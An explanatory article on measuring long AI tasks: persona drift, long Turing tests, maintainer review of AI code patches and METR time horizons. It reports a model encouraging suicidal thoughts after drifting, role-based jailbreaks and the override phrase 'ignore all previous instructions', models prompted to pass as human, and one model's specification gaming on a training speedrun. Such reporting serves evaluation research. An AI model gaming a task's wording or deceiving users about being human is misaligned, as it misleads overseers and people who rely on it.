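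The difficult player was only part of the problem. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o mini lasted an average of 46 turns instead of 22, and 19 of its 100 stories reached the turn limit instead of 3, but none of the 19 met all the story's goals. HiAgent, a scaffold with a better memory, reduced the share of GPT-4o mini's runs with broken plot rules from 26% to 4%. However, the share in which the model ignored the player rose from 13% to 38%, probably because HiAgent's summaries of past events left out details of what the player had done.

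Automated checking worked well here. Experts reviewed 100 of the final results and disputed four. Contradictions, like refusals, are close to matters of fact. But Ma and colleagues point out that a story without contradictions can still be dull, and scoring narrators by how long they last may favor those that let little happen. GPT-5.2 lasted 33 turns on average and got through 10% of the plot, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lasted 16 turns and got through 15%.

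Using a model as the player or user can affect the result. In 20-turn debates, Ko and Geiping found that models pull each other towards their own styles. For example, Claude Haiku strongly influenced other models, and GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A character could therefore drift partly because of the simulated user's style. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their simulated user with another model, the average scores of four systems changed by up to 0.18 points, but their order stayed the same. *Persistent Personas?* avoids this influence by using fixed questions, but this means the user never reacts to the character's answers.

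### Drift inside the model

All these methods use the text to judge drift. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and for the model's ordinary answers as an assistant, then subtracted the average of all the roles from the assistant's average. They call the resulting direction in activation space the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its default assistant character.

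They then had other models, playing users, hold conversations of up to 15 turns on four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept them near the assistant end, while users' emotional disclosures and demands that they describe their inner experience moved them away.

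This fits the results of *Persistent Personas?*, although the two studies start with the model in different roles. Practical requests draw a model towards its assistant character, which counts as drift if it is supposed to be Lestat and as stability if it is supposed to be the assistant.

Conversation length may cause less of this movement than the word "drift" suggests. The meaning of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. So the model's position depends mostly on the user's latest message, and a conversation can reach an extreme because the user's messages gradually become more extreme.

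Models that had moved away from the assistant end of the axis were more likely to answer harmful questions, and Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts in a simulated user in distress. Limiting how far activations could move along the axis reduced harmful answers to role-based jailbreaks (prompts that use a role to get around safety training) by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

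The axis is a limited measure of role-play. It requires access to a model's internals, and it shows how far the model is from the assistant but not which character it is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, so a model could switch between them with little change in the measurement. The axis also wouldn't show that a model had contradicted its character's established traits, for example by having the detective who can't drive drive a car.

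## Passing as human, or as a particular person, in a long conversation

In a Turing test, a model plays an ordinary person, and the user tries to tell it apart from a real one. In role-play, by contrast, the user knows that the vampire or innkeeper is a model. Scoring a Turing test looks easy because nobody has to grade the conversation, only check whether the user correctly guessed which speaker was human.

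Alan Turing described the test in 1950 as an "imitation game". *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the first stage, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Most modern versions skip the first stage. The interrogator talks to a person and a machine that both claim to be human, and the machine passes if the interrogator does no better than guessing.

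### Five minutes with a stranger

The best-known recent test is reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which came out as a preprint in 2025 and in *PNAS* in May 2026. The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness being questioned. The interrogator chatted with the witness and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

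The AI systems were GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen prompted each language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. In some games the prompt also included the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had tried five prompts on seven models beforehand, and this persona worked best.

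The table shows each system's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it over the real person.

| AI system | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
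| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. Small samples make passing easier, because a real difference can go undetected. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42% of its 76 games with online participants, which was not significantly below 50%. The result for GPT-4.5 with a persona doesn't have this weakness, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

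A machine can beat real people at seeming human because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how a person behaves. The human witnesses were being themselves, and some did not fit that idea well. The researchers suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

### What interrogators asked and noticed

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and many said they just had a feeling.

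Interrogators were most often right when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few did either, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. When explaining their verdicts, interrogators were most accurate if they cited how the witness handled questions, or the witness not knowing something an AI would know. Interrogators who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better.

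The conversations contained more clues than people used. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. The human interrogators had been right on 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector that relies on statistical patterns in the text, was right on 89%, Claude Opus 4.6 on 78% and GPT-5.5 on 76%.

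The persona that fooled people also made the AI witnesses harder for the two language models to detect. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96% on AI witnesses without a persona to 59% on those with one, GPT-5.5's from 93% to 58%, and people's from 69% to 40%. GPTZero was about equally accurate on both groups, but it detected ELIZA only 59% of the time, while the two language models detected ELIZA every time. Both language models are newer than the AI witnesses and may have seen similar text in training, so they might be less accurate against models of their own generation.

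*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether people fail because there are no clues or because they miss them. More than 3,800 people saw pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. A simple statistical classifier, using features such as length, typos and punctuation, identified the source with 98% accuracy for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, so GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones but still easy to distinguish statistically. People found it much harder. On a sensitivity scale where 0 means guessing, they scored 0.77 when looking for GPT-5's answer and 0.27 when looking for the human one. GPT-5 scored 2.09 and 2.01 on the same tasks.

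The experiment used single answers, so it doesn't show how much people would have learned by asking a follow-up question. But together the two studies show that a model can pass with ordinary judges even when its text is still quite distinguishable from a person's.

### Fifteen minutes

Because five minutes is a short time to question someone, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with games fixed at 15 minutes. The 205 new online participants played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its 150 games, Llama 3.1 405B won 56% of 151 and ELIZA won 17% of 95. The two language models tested also passed by the researchers' standard, and there was borderline evidence that GPT-5 did better than the human witnesses.

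So the short time limit alone doesn't explain why the models passed the first test. It is harder to tell whether the extra ten minutes helped the interrogators. Among online participants, Llama's win rate had been 65% in the short games and ELIZA's had been 27%. Both systems did worse in the longer version, but either drop could be chance. GPT-5's result can't be compared with GPT-4.5's in the same way, because the model changed along with the time limit.

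Interrogators also had to split the fifteen minutes between two simultaneous conversations. At the same typing speed, an interrogator who spent two hours with one candidate would see about 350 messages, 16 times as many as in each of these conversations. The experiment offers little evidence about conversations of that length or about interrogators with special training.

Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and got a very different result. Of 37 interrogators, 36 correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, although only 16 of another 37 could tell a man posing as a woman from a real woman. They argue that the usual five-minute limit is too short. Their games against the model lasted 14 minutes on average, but interrogators were no more accurate in longer games. Interrogators stopped when they had made up their minds, so difficult games may have run longer, which would hide any benefit from the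 extra time. The prompt, which required formal language, is probably a bigger reason for the model's failure than the extra time. GPT-4o without a persona also did badly in the five-minute experiment.

### Two proposals for a two-hour test

The most detailed plan for a longer test comes from a bet made in 2002. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. The stakes of $20,000 will go to the winner's chosen charity. The terms, in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, are as follows:

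- A committee of three, with one member for each side and a third in the middle, chooses three judges and three human foils. The foils are the people competing with the computer, and the judges must not know them.
- Each judge interviews the computer and every foil by text message for two hours each. This makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all.
- All the candidates may invent a life history.
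- Each judge then decides whether each candidate is human or a machine. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three foils.
- A session consists of at least three such trials.

The Metaculus forecasting question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) describes a test that is stricter in one way and more lenient in another. "Long" means at least two consecutive hours, "informed" means that the judges and human participants all have expert knowledge of current AI and the ways it fails, and "adversarial" means that they all do their best to expose the machine. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants.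 With five human participants, half the judges need only rate it as more human than one participant.

Neither test appears to have been passed, or attempted under its full rules. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed a Turing test. Kurzweil had an interest in agreeing, but he found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In October 2025 both tests were still open questions on Metaculus. Forecasters gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass the bet's test before 2030 (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). Their median date for a machine passing the expert test was 10 May 2029. In May 2026 Jones and Bergen still listed tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert interrogators,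 as future work.

### What the extra time adds

A model can pass as human for five minutes with a few details, such as a name and a course of study, but over two hours it has to invent a childhood, jobs and family quarrels, with dates that add up. An interrogator can ask in the tenth minute when the family moved house, and in the hundredth how old the model's sister was when she changed schools, to check whether the answers agree. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) argue opposite sides, but Kurzweil accepts that having to invent a life makes the machine's task harder than that of the human foils, who can use their own. He also notes that most people can't invent a fully convincing life either.

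The whole conversation will probably fit in the model's context. Even if all 350 messages reached the 300-character limit in Jones and Bergen's experiments, it would total about 26,000 tokens, which current models can easily handle. Persona drift is the greater danger, since it occurs even when the role description is still in context. A careful imitation also has to include some forgetting, because few people could repeat the exact wording of something they typed ninety minutes earlier.

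More time is most useful to an interrogator who knows how to probe. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Two hours of friendly conversation would mostly produce more small talk. An expert could instead use the time for dozens of small experiments, such as asking a question with a false premise, teaching the machine a made-up game and playing it, or suddenly typing nonsense. If each experiment independently had a 2% chance of exposing the machine, the chance of catching it would be 18% after ten experiments and 87% after a hundred.

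Interrogators also get tired. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared online discussions by humans with discussions generated by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B. They did better with moderately long discussions than with very short ones, but were close to chance once a discussion reached 16 posts, possibly because they had lost focus. They were only reading, and someone asking questions may stay alert for longer. Still, the terms of the bet require every judge to conduct eight hours of interviews and every foil to answer questions for six. A foil who starts giving short, careless answers in the sixth hour may seem more human, or more like a chatbot that has lost track of the conversation.

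### Three judges are too few

Suppose a machine is good but far from perfect, and each judge detects it 65% of the time. Each judge is then fooled with a probability of 0.35. If the judges decide independently, the chance that the machine fools at least two of three is:

3 × 0.35² × 0.65 + 0.35³ = 0.239 + 0.043 = 0.28

A machine that the judges usually detect would therefore satisfy this rule 28% of the time, and a machine that fools each judge 65% of the time would fail it just as often.

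The ranking rule makes a lucky pass less likely, but its result also depends on chance. A machine exactly as convincing as the three foils would place randomly among the four, and would satisfy the rule only somewhat more than half the time.

A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how to combine them. The machine that judges detect 65% of the time has a 63% chance of satisfying the two-of-three rule in at least one of three trials, a 19% chance in at least two, and a 2% chance in all three. The committee's choice of how to combine the trials could affect the outcome of the bet more than a year of progress in AI.

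Using more judges would solve the problem but take much more time. With nine judges and a majority rule, the same machine would still pass 17% of the time. With 100 judges, the chance falls below one in a thousand, but if each judge interviewed four candidates for two hours each, the interviews would take 800 hours of the judges' time. Jones and Bergen could run hundreds of games because the games were short.

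### Imitating a particular person

Researchers can test a model that imitates a particular person more specifically, by comparing its answers with the person's own. In 2023 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, with David Schwitzgebel, trained GPT-3 further on Daniel Dennett's books and articles. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without choosing the best ones. Readers then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

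Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked the right answer out of five 51% of the time. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than guessing. The experts' 51% is better than it looks, because choosing among five answers is harder than choosing between two. On the usual statistical model of such choices, it corresponds to about 75% with two answers.

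GPT-3 dates from 2020, and later models are much better mimics. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, for example, expert readers usually found a fine-tuned GPT-4o's imitation of a famous author closer to the author's style than a trained human writer's imitation. But that study compared the model with other imitators, while the Dennett study compared GPT-3 with Dennett himself.

In both studies the readers judged short texts and couldn't ask questions. An interrogator who could talk to the imitation for two hours might ask it to defend an answer, then check whether the defence fits its earlier answers. A friend of Dennett's could ask about a dinner they had both attended. A model that fails such a question may only lack the information, so the result is a poor measure of its ability to imitate.

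Interviews can supply that information. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans for two-hour interviews about their lives. They gave each transcript to GPT-4o and had it answer survey questions as that person. Its answers matched the person's on 69% of questions in a long-running national survey.

To judge whether 69% is good, the researchers had the participants take the same survey again two weeks later. People matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time. Dividing the model's figure by this one gives a normalised accuracy:

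normalised accuracy = 0.69 / 0.81 = 0.85

A person's consistency on a retest is the ceiling for a perfect copy's expected score. Suppose someone is slightly undecided about a question and answers "yes" nine times in ten. Two of their answers, given on separate occasions, agree with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A perfect copy would waver in the same way, so it would also agree with the person 82% of the time. A test that required 95% agreement would reject both the copy and the person.

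A program can exceed that ceiling by wavering less than the person does, which makes it less like the person. If it always answers "yes", it will agree with the person 90% of the time. Researchers who want an imitation rather than a prediction should therefore also check whether the program's answers vary as much as the person's.

The 85% also includes much that has little to do with the individual. Agents given only basic demographic facts, such as age and sex, reached about 71%, so the two-hour interview added about 14 points. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built similar "digital twins" from long questionnaires and compared them with the real people in 19 new studies. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's.

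Researchers could use the same retest idea for conversations by interviewing a person twice, some weeks apart, and interviewing the imitation once. People who know the person well would read the first interview, then decide whether each of the other two came from the same speaker. If they accepted the real second interview only 80% of the time, an imitation they accepted 75% of the time would be very good.

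### Whether passing shows ability

A common objection to the Turing test is that it measures imitation and the skill of the judges, and intelligence only incidentally. Jones and Bergen's results support this objection. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA but won no more often. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. Adding a persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making it more capable. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

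The test can penalise ability. A witness who answers a hard organic chemistry question in three seconds will look like a machine, so a capable model has to pretend not to know the answer.

Kurzweil replies that the weakness lies in the judges. A competent interrogator can move between science, personal history, current events and feelings, and test almost any ability that shows in writing. In his view, no set of tricks would fool such an interrogator. Rapaport explains that Turing similarly compared the test to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

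This is a good argument for a test with expert interrogators, but not for the tests researchers have run. Ordinary interrogators could have examined the witnesses' reasoning, but they mostly chose to chat. A pass under expert questioning would be much stronger evidence, though only of the abilities the experts tested.

Kapor expected such questioning to expose any machine. He argued that people learn most of what they know from having bodies and feelings, and that much of this knowledge is never written down, so a machine can't get it by reading. But questions about human experience were among the least effective in the five-minute games, probably because people have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. A shrewder interrogator might still find something that people know but rarely write down.

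An evaluator who mainly wants to know what a model can do could keep the expert questioning but stop asking the model to pass as human. The model would then gain nothing from misspelling words or pretending to be ignorant. However, the test would no longer produce a simple right-or-wrong verdict, and the examiner would have to judge how good the answers were.

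## Software that passes its tests but is not accepted by maintainers

Writing software seems to be the easiest long task to score, because a computer can run a program and check what it does. Evaluators don't need readers or interrogators, and they can reuse the same tests for every new model. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

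Each SWE-bench problem begins with an issue, which is a report of a bug or a request for a feature. In the original project, a programmer wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code) to address the issue and submitted it as a pull request. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for its code, reviewed the patch before merging it into the project. SWE-bench gives an agent the issue and the code as it stood before this fix, then runs tests from the original pull request on the agent's patch. The patch should make the tests that failed before the fix pass, without breaking those that already passed. The benchmark does not include a review by the maintainers.

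### What unit tests leave out

A unit test checks one small piece of a program. For example, one task in a study described below required a function that cuts text only between visible characters, so that a family emoji, which a computer stores as several symbols, stays whole. One of the task's 26 tests calls the function to get the second of three emojis and checks that it returns the pizza emoji.

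A function can pass all 26 tests and still be unacceptable. It may lack documentation that tells other programmers how to use it, or tests that protect it from later changes. It may be hard to read or duplicate something the project already has. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper from the software company Tessl, that hidden unit tests can't detect a poor choice of abstractions or a bad fit with the project's architecture. An agent can therefore pass every test while making the code worse in ways a reviewer would notice immediately.

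Test results can also be wrong about whether the code works. Gorinova and colleagues cite an analysis in which 7.8% of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests failed other tests written by the projects' developers. Conversely, a good solution can fail the tests, for instance if they require function names it doesn't use.

### No mergeable patches among fifteen

In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared whether an agent's code passed tests with whether maintainers would accept it. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted 18 real issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Human maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to fix each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent didn't see the tests, which came from the people who had originally fixed the issues.

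The agent passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found that none was good enough to merge as submitted. The table shows how often each of five types of failure occurred.

| Type of failure | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
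| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of these faults. Submissions that passed the tests had about as many faults outside the core function as those that failed, so passing was a poor guide to the rest of the work. The researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable. For submissions that had passed the tests, the estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original programmers needed for the whole job.

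The sample is small. If 10% of an agent's patches were mergeable, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of finding none in 15 attempts, and only four of the reviewed submissions had passed the tests. The reviewers were METR's own researchers, who called their repair times rough. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, so a programmer working alone on a small tool might have accepted some of these patches.

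METR took the tasks from an earlier experiment in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. The repair times make that result a little less surprising, because a developer may still have to spend half an hour improving working code.

### Blind review by maintainers

In March 2026 METR published a larger study with four maintainers as reviewers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, all paid by the hour. They reviewed 296 AI patches for SWE-bench Verified issues and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which patches came from people, but they may have recognised some of the human ones or guessed from the style of the code.

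The AI patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released between mid-2024 and September 2025. For each patch, the maintainers decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave a reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. METR asked them to review as they normally would but to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any, which made the standard more lenient than in the August study. The tasks were also much smaller, with human patches changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the August study.

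The main analysis counts every patch that failed the automated tests as rejected. This is probably fair to the agents, because the maintainers also reviewed 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work.

### What the gap of 24 points compares

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged all of them. On average, the maintainers considered the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about finishing touches that maintainers disagree about. The projects' standards may also have changed since the patches were merged.

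METR uses the 68% as a baseline, much as researchers divide a model's score by a person's consistency on a retest. The calculation is:

adjusted merge rate = share of AI attempts that maintainers would merge / 0.68

If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's attempts, the adjusted rate is 50%. The automated score needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests. METR reports an average gap between the automated score and the maintainer merge rate of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. The next table gives approximate averages derived from these figures and the baseline.

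| | Pass the tests | Maintainers would merge |
|---|---|---|
| AI attempts | 57.6% | 22.7% |
| Human patches | 100% | 68% |
| AI rate divided by human rate | 57.6% | 33.4% |

The 24-point gap is the difference between the two figures in the last row. Both figures cover the same AI attempts, but each uses a different standard and is measured relative to how human patches fare under that standard. The gap is not the difference between AI and human acceptance rates, or the share of test-passing AI patches that maintainers rejected. That share was about 60%, compared with 32% for the human patches.

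Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers sometimes reject a good patch but never accept a bad one. They accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, which the adjustment raises to 58%. If they also accepted a tenth of the bad patches, the true share of good ones would be 51%. The adjustment may therefore overstate the share of the agents' patches that are good.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The tests still look too lenient at either end of the range, so the conclusion that they overstate the agents' success is better supported than the 24-point estimate of the gap.

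Much also depends on the reviewer. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, and the two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches, so we can't tell whether pytest has higher standards or a stricter reviewer.

Maintainers rejected patches for reasons including poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project, and failure to fix the original problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing patches fell short on quality, so its merge rate was hardly better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models in that area.

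### One attempt, without feedback

METR warns against reading the results as proof that agents can't meet maintainers' standards. Each agent submitted its work once, while the human patches in the study had already been through the usual process of comments, revision and resubmission. Many of the faults that maintainers found, such as ignoring a project's conventions, might disappear after a single comment or with better instructions at the start. For a fairer comparison, METR suggests that future work measure how long an agent and a person each take to reach a finished patch.

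The scaffold also affects results, and METR used patches from only one. On Terminal-Bench, a different test of computer work, Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 58% to 80% depending on the scaffold, according to figures that Gorinova and colleagues collected. We don't know whether a better scaffold would raise merge rates as much as test scores. The gap between the two might widen with a scaffold designed to pass tests, or narrow with one that includes a reviewing agent.

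Evidence from actual use suggests that agents' patches do better when people are involved. Gorinova and colleagues cite 456,000 pull requests by agents, with acceptance rates of 35% to 64%. Those rates are below the 70%-plus that leading models score on SWE-bench Verified, but well above the unadjusted 23% in METR's study. The comparison is loose because people choose which jobs to give an agent, may discard its worst attempts, and can ask for revisions, and because some projects are less demanding than scikit-learn.

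### Whether the gap is closing

In METR's data, the adjusted merge rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 percentage points a year, which would mean the gap was growing. METR considers this weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the analysis includes only models that were the best available at release. For scikit-learn alone, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

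*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, reanalysed the merge rates and drew a stronger conclusion, that models had not improved at programming for more than a year. It compared three descriptions of the data: a steady rise, a single step up in late 2024, and no change. It tested each by repeatedly leaving out a data point, fitting the rest, and measuring the squared error in predicting the missing point. The average error was 0.0129 for the rise, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for no change.

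Five models are too few to support that. In square-root terms, the typical prediction missed by about 11 percentage points with a rising line and 10 with a flat one, hardly a difference. This kind of test also favors a flat line, because a slope fitted to four noisy points can easily miss the fifth. The reanalysis does show that METR's merge rates are no evidence of steady improvement, but they are not good evidence of a standstill either. No model in the data is newer than September 2025, so neither analysis covers the much stronger models released in 2026.

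### The time horizon

METR is best known for a different measure, the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR pays skilled programmers to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve:

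P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. For example, if b is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model has a two-thirds chance on a one-hour task and a one-third chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 30 minutes.

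A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work, and agents usually finish much faster. The people timed were new to the code, so they took longer than someone who knows it well would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task must be a connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task.

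METR's standard tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear goals and automatic scoring. The March study shows how much the scoring matters. METR calculated horizons from the same SWE-bench patches twice, first counting a patch as a success if it passed the tests, then only if maintainers would accept it.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
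|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The exact figures are unreliable because SWE-bench gives human times only in broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and has few very short or very long tasks. The choice of tasks also matters a lot. With automatic scoring, GPT-5's horizon is 39 minutes on SWE-bench but 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's standard tasks. Still, every model had a shorter horizon under the maintainers' standard than under automatic scoring.

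### Where the time horizon stands in late 2026

METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, but even the new version had few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The results also became more sensitive to the method of analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. From May, METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

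METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Its title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure." Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

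The update also included more open-ended work, where models did worse. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The doubling time appears more reliable than any one horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individuals differ from one another.

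However, increasing a time horizon by the same factor may not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

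For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon measured by tests was six times the horizon measured by maintainers' judgments. Dividing the working week by six would not reliably estimate how much acceptable work a late-2026 model can do, because the ratio comes from small patches by a model more than a year old. Newer models may have improved more on quality than on passing tests, or less.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is still large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the companies' own figures for real work with horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference may arise because the estimates extrapolate METR's trend instead of measuring the models on METR's tasks, and some because the companies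 define tasks and count successes differently.

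## Open-ended research carried out by AI agents

METR's staff had no score to go by when they rejected the evaluations that models had designed, so they relied on their own sense of what makes an evaluation useful. Much research depends on similar judgment. Researchers choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it, and judge whether the answer is worth reporting, and they can make a mistake at any of these steps without failing a test.

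Some research has a measurable target. In the CIFAR speedrun, for example, competitors train a neural network to recognise images with 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on a single graphics processor (GPU). According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable 5 reached the state of the art on this task, but also engaged in specification gaming (satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose). *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several other measurable tasks on which agents have beaten human experts. On such tasks, an agent can try hundreds of approaches and keep whichever scores best, but this doesn't help it choose a good research question.

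### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking is easiest in mathematics, where a researcher can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Models have solved major open problems in mathematics. OpenAI announced one example in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (2026).

Algorithms can also be easy to check. AlphaEvolve, one of the systems that Kirgis and colleagues list, uses a language model to propose changes to a program and tests each new version automatically. It has found improvements on mathematical and computing tasks.

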